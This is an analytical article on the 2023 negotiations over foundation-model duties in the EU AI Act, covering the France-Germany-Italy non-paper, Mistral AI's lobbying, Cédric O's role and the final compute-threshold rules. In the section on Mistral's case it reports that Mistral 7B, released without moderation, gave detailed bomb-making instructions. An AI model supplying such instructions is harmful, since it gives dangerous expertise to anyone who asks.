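# SaferAI, Siméon Campos and the 2023 fight over foundation models in the EU AI Act

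## The proposal to exempt foundation models, and Mistral's case for it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Private and public organisations anywhere in the world must comply with it, in stages, if they take part in supplying AI systems or models to the EU market (Ho-Dac, 2024, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*). In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations over the text, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties on foundation models out of it. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many different applications. The best-known example at the time was GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The French company Mistral AI, then about half a year old, lobbied for the exemption. SaferAI, a French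 organisation that works on AI risk management, and its founder Siméon Campos publicly opposed the exemption.

### From the 2021 draft to the tiered approach

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It sorts systems into bands by the harm their use could do, with heavier duties for higher risks. According to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023), the version before negotiators in mid-2023 banned systems with unacceptable risks, such as those that classify people by their social behaviour, and treated as high-risk the systems that affect health, rights, the environment or election outcomes. A tool that helps a hospital choose treatments and one that suggests recipes can run on the same model, but under this approach only the hospital tool carries heavy duties.

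The 2021 draft contained nothing about the shared model underneath. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) says this was because the general public hardly knew of such models yet. The Council, which represents the member states, began to address them before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, added an article under which a general-purpose system would be subject to duties only once someone used it for a specific purpose that the Act covered. The French presidency of early 2022 went further and attached certain duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency after it wanted such systems to meet every high-risk duty. So the Council had accepted, under France's presidency, that a maker could have duties because of possible uses as well as actual ones.

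Parliament went further in June 2023, when Article 28b of its text brought the term "foundation model" into the draft law and placed duties on the developers of all such models, whatever their risk category. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published in Social Europe, Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called this basically a duty of due diligence. Developers would have to show that they had done everything they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and lower the environmental impact of their models.

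Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between the two in which the Commission also takes part. Staff prepare for these in technical meetings. The Council presidency, held by Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for the member states within a mandate they set, so a few large governments can stall a trilogue without attending it.

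At the trilogue of 24 October 2023 the two sides seemed close to a deal. Parliament gave up on uniform rules for all foundation models, and the talks turned to a tiered approach, with light duties for every model and stricter ones for the most capable. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a critical statement from an industry body and three companies, sets out the Spanish plan in some detail:

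- **All foundation models.** Developers would document the model and its training, run benchmark evaluations, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- **"Very capable" foundation models.** Developers of models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would have additional duties, among them red-teaming by vetted outsiders.
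- **Widely used general-purpose systems.** A separate tier would cover finished products with more than a set number of business or private users.

According to Taylor Wessing, a Spanish draft of 5 November would also have required every developer to show compliance with copyright law, and developers of the most powerful models to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. Two days later Spain proposed how to enforce the duties. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes exclusive powers for the Commission to investigate compliance with some of them, on its own initiative or after a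 complaint, with a right to demand access to the model.

### The non-paper of 18 November

The plan ran into trouble on 9 November, when national officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications objected to any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's negotiators then broke off a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. Taylor Wessing dates both events to 9 November, but Zenner's account in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* suggests the walkout was on Friday 10 November. At the time, Zenner put the chance of the law passing at 10 percent at most. By the following Wednesday he was back to even odds.

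France and Germany led the resistance at first. On Saturday 18 November, they and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is a document that sets out governments' position without formally tabling it. It starts from the premise that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the inherent risks lie in the application. The three governments therefore accepted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning products available for specific applications, but rejected rules for the *models* inside them. Under this distinction, as Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

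The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. The mandatory part was the model card, which every developer would have to write and make available for each foundation model, describing how it works, what it can do and its limits. Developers' own best practices would set the standard. The governments' examples, taken from existing industry practice, were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

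An AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system might follow, but only after an observation period of unspecified length, repeated breaches of the transparency requirements that developers failed to correct, an analysis and an impact assessment.

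The governments also ruled out a two-tier approach. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relays reporting by Reuters, they reasoned that a code binding only the major providers, most of them American, might lead customers to trust the smaller European ones less. The same report describes the commitments as voluntary but binding on companies that sign up, which doesn't fit well with the word "mandatory". The difference would have been small in practice, because for some time the only penalty for ignoring the code would have been publicity.

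The obligation was also narrow, since it required only disclosure. A developer whose card reported alarming red-teaming results would still have complied. Under the tiered approach, the strongest models would have faced outside testing and audits as well.

### Deadlock

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes an unnamed parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." Voss publicly rejected the proposal, arguing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was asking for in the law.

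There had been some room for compromise. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that on 15 November Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, suggested taking the rules on foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future EU body and to implementing acts, though he added that delegation was "not the desired scenario". On 19 November the Commission proposed its own text. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", adopted the model cards, and kept extra monitoring for models with systemic risk, which would initially be measured by training compute. It relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions.

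This became the working basis but did not settle the dispute. By 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's side would accept a code of conduct if basic legal obligations came with it, but still wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The member states' ambassadors were to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the trilogue that everyone hoped would be the last. If that trilogue failed, there would be little time for another attempt before the European elections of June 2024.

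### Mistral's case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, made the argument before the governments did. In early October, in a talk covered by Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. The company had just released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation mechanism. When asked, the model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the chatbots of Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to provide. Mensch said this was no mistake. He thought the safest approach was to release a model that can answer anything and let application makers decide what it may answer in their products. He held those makers responsible for safe distribution, but accepted that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for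 building guardrails.

Mensch made the legal argument on 16 November, two days before the non-paper, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. He pointed out that nobody regulates the C language because it can be used to write malware; instead, the law bans malware and engineers strengthen networks. He argued that a language model is a more abstract way of programming computers than C, and that nothing in its behaviour justifies treating it differently in law.

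This argument is serious because a model's risk depends heavily on where it is used, and the firm that builds the product chooses the users, the data and the filters. A duty on the model applies equally to a hospital tool and a recipe generator built on it, so it adds cost where there is little harm to prevent. It also departs from the Act's 2021 design, which most of industry and many governments had accepted.

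The comparison with C is weaker in what the tool contributes. A programmer has to know how to write malware to produce it in C, but Mistral 7B supplied the bomb instructions itself. The real disagreement was over whether a foundation model is closer to an inert tool or to a source of expertise, and that question becomes more pressing as models grow more capable.

Mistral's other argument concerned competition. Taylor Wessing reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading German developer of foundation models, feared a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals that were already far ahead in computing resources, funding, data and talent. Mensch explained the argument under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He said regulation favours big companies because it adds a cost that only solid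 companies can absorb. Mistral had 1,000 people by then, five of them working on compliance. He said this was manageable for Mistral, but a founder facing the same rules would be frightened off and tempted to leave for the United States.

Those five people deal with data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of model duties alone. For the Mistral of 2023, which had 22 employees by one count, even two or three such posts would have been a burden. But the tiered approach reserved its expensive duties for the most powerful models, which Taylor Wessing expected to come mainly from outside Europe. A small European developer would mainly have faced the lowest tier's documentation requirements, and the non-paper would have required much of that documentation anyway.

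Mistral's allies were less categorical than Mensch. Aleph Alpha co-signed the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which criticised the compute threshold. The signatories argued that the number of operations used in training does not determine how much risk a model poses, and that any fixed figure would need constant updating and be easy to evade. They also complained of vague requirements and bureaucratic cost. But they said they were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach" and proposed one based on openness. All developers would have to document their models and test them internally. Those who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would face external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. This proposal was considerably stricter than what the German government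 signed three and a half weeks later.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, backed the three governments on 30 November and shared the objection to compute thresholds. But its members also included downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, many of them small. These companies would carry the legal duties for high-risk uses, and without proper documentation they would face a liability they could not manage. The association therefore supported obligations on model developers towards downstream providers, with a clearly defined list of minimum requirements. This complicates the claim that lighter rules for models help small European businesses, because most of those businesses buy models rather than train them.

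### Cédric O and the question of influence

Mistral lobbied largely through Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of his hearing before the same inquiry, he was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, through his consulting firm, and its public-affairs adviser until February 2024. O was one of three people who initiated an open letter from 150 European companies warning that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

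On 26 November 2023 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected to O's role, telling him on X that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". French senators also criticised him, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The group writes that after O left office the HATVP, the French authority that polices conflicts of interest among public officials, barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also quotes him as saying in 2022, while still in office, "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States.

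Neither Meyer nor Corporate Europe Observatory reports a formal complaint. The closest the matter came to an official discussion was in February 2026, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). The deputy Philippe Latombe asked the HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about press reports that the authority had been too permissive with a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied for it in Brussels. The description fits O, though Latombe gave no name. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce the conditions it sets, and pointed to a new plan of checks, but he did not say that anyone had broken the conditions.

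Latombe presided over O's hearing three months later and opened it by stating O's role at Mistral. Nobody mentioned the HATVP or a complaint. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed O on having changed sides, remarking that people do not speak in quite the same way for a state as for a company. He answered that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He said the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, after he had left government. He called the original draft very balanced and said he favoured strict rules for high-risk uses, including AI for children, the field of his new company. But he said it made no sense for a rule to depend on the computing power used in training, regardless of whether the model was later used to study clouds for the weather service or to recommend cat videos.

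That reply is partly convincing, because a minister who wanted more regulation of uses could consistently oppose regulation of models a year later. But the dates do not fully support it. Parliament had adopted its duties on foundation models in June 2023, and the Council had begun to attach duties to general-purpose AI under the French presidency, for most of which O was still in office. The reply also does not address Tegmark's original objection to a former minister lobbying on his old portfolio, which is a problem whether or not the minister's opinions have changed.

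The companies' access to officials is well documented. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded, and the company was among the guests at a dinner with President Macron. O and Mensch both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show that it insisted on rules for applications only.

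The claim that this access produced the non-paper is an inference. Corporate Europe Observatory says the two companies "tipped the scales", and Vranken's article comes from the same organisation, so it is not independent support. Its most striking evidence is a post by Stanislas Polu, who attended the Macron dinner and marvelled that the state had announced something based on what he had said a week earlier. Polu runs a different start-up, Dust, and the quoted words do not mention the AI Act. Meyer was more careful and wrote only that the two governments' motives were "likely" close to home. The non-paper resembles the Commission's original design and the German industry associations' position as closely as it resembles Mensch's statement. Both governments also had their own reasons for wanting national AI champions. The companies probably strengthened a position that Paris and Berlin already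 leaned towards, but the published record does not show by how much.

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* showed that the company had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for softer rules in the name of European independence. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The overlap does not show that Microsoft directed what Mistral said.

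## What Campos and SaferAI said and did in November and December 2023

SaferAI works on methods for auditing general-purpose AI and managing its risks. Campos founded it and was its president, according to his biography as a 2024 fellow of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. He had worked for a year on a language-model start-up in 2021 and co-founded EffiSciences, which trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. He also took part in the international and European standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, focusing on risk-management standards for large language models. It is unclear how large SaferAI was in 2023 or who funded it. An undated funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, suggests that it was small, though the appeal may describe a later year. At the time of the appeal, Campos drew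 no salary and lived on other grants, and SaferAI wanted another $300,000, partly to pay him and hire researchers.

SaferAI had a stake in the outcome. It develops audit methods, so it would have had more to do under the tiered approach, which included outside testing and audits, than under the non-paper.

The role of Campos and SaferAI in the dispute is much harder to trace. No dated post on X, press quotation or SaferAI statement from the weeks before the December deal has been found. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, a long article that quotes ministers, company founders and a member of the European Parliament, mentions neither of them. Campos may have commented publicly, since posts on X quickly become hard to find, but his grounds for opposing the exemption remain unknown. In July 2023 he had called for unprecedented safety measures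 in the development of the most capable AI systems, which suggests some sympathy for duties on developers, but he wrote that four months before the non-paper.

Campos may have signed one of two collective texts, but nothing confirms that he or SaferAI signed either. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) appeared in Le Monde on 27 November. It was written by a group of fourteen AI specialists, but the newspaper's introduction names only those three. The other text is a letter, covered by Euractiv, in which researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups backed the Spanish presidency's plan. *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (Open Markets Institute, 2023) confirms that the institute, an American anti-monopoly group, signed the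 letter.

The published arguments came from other opponents, and without a statement from Campos there is no way to tell where his differed from theirs.

### Flaws that come with the model

Mensch argued that risk arises from how AI is used, so the law should address whoever controls that use. Bengio and colleagues replied that companies build generative AI in two phases: a developer trains the foundation model, and someone then builds it into a system. The signatories called foundation models notoriously unreliable and said that even their designers do not understand precisely how the models work. On this view, the flaws enter in the first phase, but the three governments wanted to place nearly all the duties on companies in the second. The signatories concluded in the op-ed that developers of any nationality must take their share of responsibility from the design stage.

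This answers Mensch's argument directly by denying that a model is like the C language. A programmer can work out what a line of C will do, but nobody can do that for a large language model. However, the op-ed moves quickly from the claim that the flaw arises with the developer to the claim that the developer must deal with it. A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot see how the developer trained it, but it can test the model on its own tasks, restrict what customers may do with it, filter the answers or switch to another model. These measures could achieve a good deal for a hospital tool.

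They have no effect on a person who downloads an open model such as Mistral 7B and uses it directly. No application maker is involved in that case, so under Mensch's division of labour nobody does the safety work. The op-ed does not make this point, though it is probably the most damaging one for a company that publishes its models.

Another argument concerned harm done before anyone uses a model. TIME cites a report that the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published earlier in 2023 with the signatures of more than 50 experts and institutions. The report argued that developers may violate people's privacy when they collect training data, and that only rules on the models themselves can address such risks. If so, an engine "devoid of usage" would already have done some harm. This answers Mensch, but EU data protection law already covered the collection of personal data,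 so the AI Act did not necessarily have to cover it too.

The Future of Life Institute disputed the claim that no other product faces regulation at the level of the model. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* points out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. This makes the model a product in its own right, so the non-paper's distinction between models and systems looks less natural. The argument fits OpenAI better than Mistral in autumn 2023, because Mistral's first model was free to download. The institute also overstated the three governments' position when it wrote that they wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since they wanted model cards to be compulsory.

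### Who would bear the cost

Both sides claimed to speak for European business. Bengio and colleagues argued that an exemption would shift the burden of compliance to companies in sensitive sectors, which would still have legal duties for their AI products and would have to answer for a model's unreliability while its developer did not. The op-ed names aerospace, car manufacturing, construction, agriculture, health and energy as industries that succeed by mastering critical functions and making them dependable. An unreliable component that nobody has to vouch for threatens that strength. Parliament's text, as the signatories described it, would have required developers to supply complete and intelligible documentation and to have independent experts test their models before release and regularly afterwards.

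ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar argument about smaller companies. In *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, it said that under an exemption, start-ups that built on foundation models would have been "entirely liable" for any harm those models caused. That goes too far, since the AI Act sets duties and fines, while other laws determine who pays compensation. But the underlying worry was reasonable, and the German AI Association shared it despite supporting the three governments.

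None of this answers Mensch's point about fixed costs, and the op-ed gives no estimate of what a developer would have to spend. Mensch was thinking of the few companies that train models, while his critics were thinking of the many that buy them. Both could be right, because a rule may save money for thousands of buyers and still ruin a start-up as small as Mistral was then. TIME reports that Cédric O had warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

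Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open access to knowledge and technology, came closer to an answer. In July it had proposed a version of the tiered approach that reserved some of the heavier duties for models in use at scale. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* argued that the Act would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage under those conditions. By mid-November the Spanish compromise contained key elements of this plan. A company that reached the upper tier would by then have customers and capital to pay for compliance, which the start-up that Mensch and O were defending did not have. Mistral could object that it hoped to reach that tier in a few years, but it too would have those resources by then.

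Bengio and colleagues also argued that the rules would help European developers, because compliance would serve as a label of trust and give them an advantage at home and abroad. The three governments had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. They worried that customers would trust small European developers less if a code bound only the big ones. Both arguments assume that buyers reward regulated suppliers. If they do, small developers should want the rules to cover them, which favours duties on every model over duties on only the largest. But Bengio and colleagues gave no evidence in the op-ed that buyers behave this way, and the label would do little for a company that could not afford to comply.

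### Codes without penalties

Bengio and colleagues thought it very uncertain whether developers would follow a voluntary code. They described AI development as a frantic and in many respects reckless race. A developer in such a race falls behind whenever it stops to test or fix a model, so it has a reason to break a code that carries no penalty. They concluded that only regulation would put enough pressure on developers. The non-paper relied on publicity instead, which might have worked on a company whose customers were hospitals or banks but would have had less effect on one that gave its models away.

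Mensch, by contrast, told TIME by email that rules for applications would be "the only enforceable regulation", but he did not explain why rules for models could not be enforced. Only a few companies trained the most capable models, while many built products on them, so a regulator enforcing rules for models would have had far fewer companies to watch. His argument is stronger for models that are already public, because no authority can recall every copy. That is a reason to test models before release, as opponents of the exemption were asking.

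Some negotiators in Parliament had rejected a weak compromise even before the non-paper. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps transparency requirements for bigger ones. "That's an absolute no go," she said. Two weeks later, Davies (2023) reported on Euronews that experts had urged European governments in another open letter to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves.

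The letter in Euractiv counted the G7 code of conduct, the British and American AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 among a growing number of "non-regulatory efforts". Europe, by contrast, could enforce a general law on AI that also covered foundation models. This implies that another voluntary code would have added little to what the G7 had already agreed. In the extract that the Open Markets Institute published, the signatories called the Spanish plan a balanced refinement of Parliament's position.

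The Le Monde op-ed instead cited the same executive order as a sign that the United States was acting while Europe backed away. The op-ed was more accurate about the order's content, since the order required developers of very large models to run safety tests and tell the government the results. But the Euractiv letter was right that the order was weaker than a law. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

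### Whose interest the exemption served

Opponents of the exemption agreed that it served special interests but disagreed about whose. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it was "presumably" meant to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Baracchi Bonvicini (2023), in a Euronews op-ed published on 6 December, the day of the planned final trilogue, wrote that the positions of France, Germany and Italy "represent non-European interests". He said that Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the file, had denounced this a few days earlier, and that a failure to agree would be one of the EU's biggest lobbying scandals. Mensch, by contrast, told TIME that regulating applications rather than models was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture", meaning rules that American companies had bent to their own advantage.

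These claims conflict less than they seem to. The exemption would have covered every foundation model, so OpenAI and Google stood to gain along with Mistral. TIME notes that large technology companies, most of them American, had lobbied to weaken the law throughout its development. Mensch's charge makes sense if only American companies could afford to meet the duties, but less sense given a plan that put the heaviest duties on the most capable models, nearly all of which were American.

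Arguments about motive also fail to address Mistral's case. If Mensch was right that a model without a use poses no risk worth regulating, it did not matter that his company would profit if everyone accepted this. A Euronews opinion piece (2023), published three days before the non-paper, avoided this problem. It mentioned O's role at Mistral but accepted that Europe should support its own AI start-ups, and called only for them to develop responsible systems.

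The companies that the rules would affect provided better evidence about who would gain. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 business members, had advised Europe's leaders to regulate foundation models, according to Baracchi Bonvicini. So had AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI. The German AI Association sided with the governments. The size of either association doesn't show how many of its members agreed with it, but the alliance's position makes it hard to believe that Mistral spoke for small European technology companies in general.

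## The agreement of December 2023

On 27 November the Spanish presidency told Parliament's negotiators that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. But the compromise it sent to the member states' ambassadors the next day, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), imposed legal obligations on developers, which the presidency described as "only very limited obligations". Developers could show that they met them by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved, and those that didn't follow the code would have to show some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission could fine any developer that broke the rules up to a percentage of its worldwide turnover, which the draft left blank.

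Here the code was a way to meet legal duties, whereas in the non-paper it would have replaced them. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate the model, document it, give downstream providers the information they needed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A model would count as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order a month earlier, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The Commission could demand documents, test a model itself and, where it found a serious systemic risk, order the developer to withdraw it. Downstream providers could complain to the Commission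 about the developer whose model they used.

France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish approach in the days before the ambassadors met, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Agence Europe reported that the ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate on 1 December.

### The final trilogue

The negotiators met at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and talked for 22 hours. Agence Europe reported that they had settled the rules on foundation models by the time they broke off on Thursday afternoon. Police use of AI took longer. They resumed on Friday morning and reached a deal that night. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) gives the total negotiating time as 37 hours.

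The deal was stricter than the Spanish draft on the compute threshold, which fell from 10^26 to 10^25, so the stricter duties would reach models trained with a tenth of the computation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written before the final text was public, reports that the negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The deal was more lenient on evaluation, requiring it only for models with systemic risk, whereas Spain had proposed requiring it of every developer.

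### France's last objections

The deal was provisional until the ambassadors approved the final wording, and France spent most of the next two months trying to change it. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that member states tried informally to influence the preamble, since the negotiators had already finalized the operative articles. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January, offered the text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. France tried to delay the vote and to gather enough governments to win concessions or reject the agreement.

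France's opposition failed mainly because its partners dropped out. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was isolated within his coalition and gave up his opposition on 30 January 2024. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it preferred to avoid a public dispute. The French government was also split. The economy ministry disliked the text, but the culture ministry wanted protection for rights holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police. On 2 February all 27 ambassadors approved the Act, though France did so "with strict conditions".

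The French economy ministry said it had come to accept the agreement "because we have been heard". Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, as what France obtained. These gains were small. The definition of systemic risk did not change, and the Spanish draft of November had already allowed the Commission to update the threshold and protected trade secrets in the documentation for downstream providers.

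### What the law requires

Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering training, testing and evaluation results. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

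Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, which makes sense because a model's weights do not reveal what it was trained on. Models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. Under the exemption, downstream providers can inspect an open model but have no legal right to the fuller documentation that the developer of a closed model owes them.

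Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing such as red-teaming, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to belong in this group. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

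Article 101, a separate provision for model providers, caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed its annual revenue, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. Early reports gave misleading figures. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, for example, gave a range from €35 million or 7 percent of turnover down to €7.5 million or 1.5 percent. Those figures describe the Act's general scale of penalties, whose top rate is for banned uses of AI.

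The table compares these rules with the three earlier positions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Tiered approach, autumn 2023 | Non-paper, 18 November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | Every model | Every model | A model card for every model | Every model, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| **Testing** | Every model, with independent experts | Internal tests for every model; outside red-teaming for the most capable | Left to developers' best practice | Models with systemic risk only; outside testers not required |
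| **Assessing and reducing risks** | Every model | The most capable models | No legal duty | Models with systemic risk only |
| **Copyright** | Summary of protected training material, for generative models | Every developer to show compliance | No legal duty | Policy and public summary for every model |
| **Enforcement** | Binding law | Binding law, with powers for the Commission | No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

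The three governments had wanted the law to avoid regulating models, apply the same rules to all developers and hold back sanctions. The Act rejected all three positions, but its specific requirements were closer to what the governments wanted than those in the October plan. Unlike that plan, the Act does not require benchmark tests or red-teaming for ordinary models, or outside testing for the most capable ones.

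Parliament kept binding rules and the upper tier, but its June text had gone much further. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, that text would have required every developer to reduce risks to democracy and the rule of law as well as to fundamental rights, and developers of generative models to design them so that they did not produce illegal content. The three governments caused only part of this loss, since Parliament had given up uniform rules in October, before they circulated the non-paper.

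The open-source exemption may have been Parliament's idea, although it looks like a favour to Mistral. When the presidency asked governments in its note of 28 November whether they could accept such an exemption, it also asked about measuring energy consumption, which was one of Parliament's priorities.

### Could the Act have killed Mistral?

Cédric O's warning in October 2023 that the Act could kill Mistral was conditional. In VentureBeat's fuller quotation, he said the Act could either kill the company or allow it to grow, depending on its final shape, with "a lot of gray zone in between". That final shape can be checked against Mistral's models with simple arithmetic.

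A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion parameters. Assume that Mistral trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 120 times below the threshold of 10^25. The assumed number of tokens hardly matters, because a model of this size would have to be trained on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, the larger model that Mistral released around the time of the deal, combines eight expert models. Even counted as eight separate models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, it would total 6.7 × 10^23, which is 15 times below the threshold.

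Mistral 7B may even fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as the threshold above which a model that generates language will usually count as general-purpose. The estimate above is just under that, but it depends on the assumed number of tokens, and about 2.4 trillion would put the model over the threshold.

So the Act as adopted could hardly have killed the Mistral of 2023. For its open models, the company faced at most a copyright policy and a summary of training content. O's warning fits Parliament's June text better, because that would have required a company of 22 people to arrange expert testing for every model. The warning would also have had some force if the negotiators had chosen the lowest threshold they discussed, 10^21, which Mistral 7B would have exceeded by a factor of 84.

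The threshold still mattered to Mistral's plans. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations in the tens of millions. Mistral announced a funding round of $415 million within days of the deal, so it could soon afford to train such a model. By the same rule of thumb, a model of 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether any later Mistral model did. But a company that can pay for such a training run is no longer the fragile start-up that O described in his warning.

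Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, thought the cost argument was weak even for smaller models. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) cites a study by the think tank The Future Society that put compliance at roughly 1 percent of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. The figure is useful for large developers but only partly answers Mensch's argument. If much of the cost is fixed, the share will be higher for a cheap model like Mistral 7B than for one that cost many times more to train.

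### Rival verdicts

VentureBeat concluded that Mistral "seems to have succeeded" in its lobbying, because of the exemption for open-source models. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the large technology companies too. It argued that most of Parliament's binding obligations had gone and that only transparency rules remained for models below the threshold, which only GPT-4 exceeded at the time. In support, it quoted Mensch, who had told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, who said that a lot of work had "led to significant improvements on the finish line".

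These remarks are good evidence that the companies could accept the result, but weaker evidence that lobbying produced it, especially since Mensch had wanted no rules for models at all.

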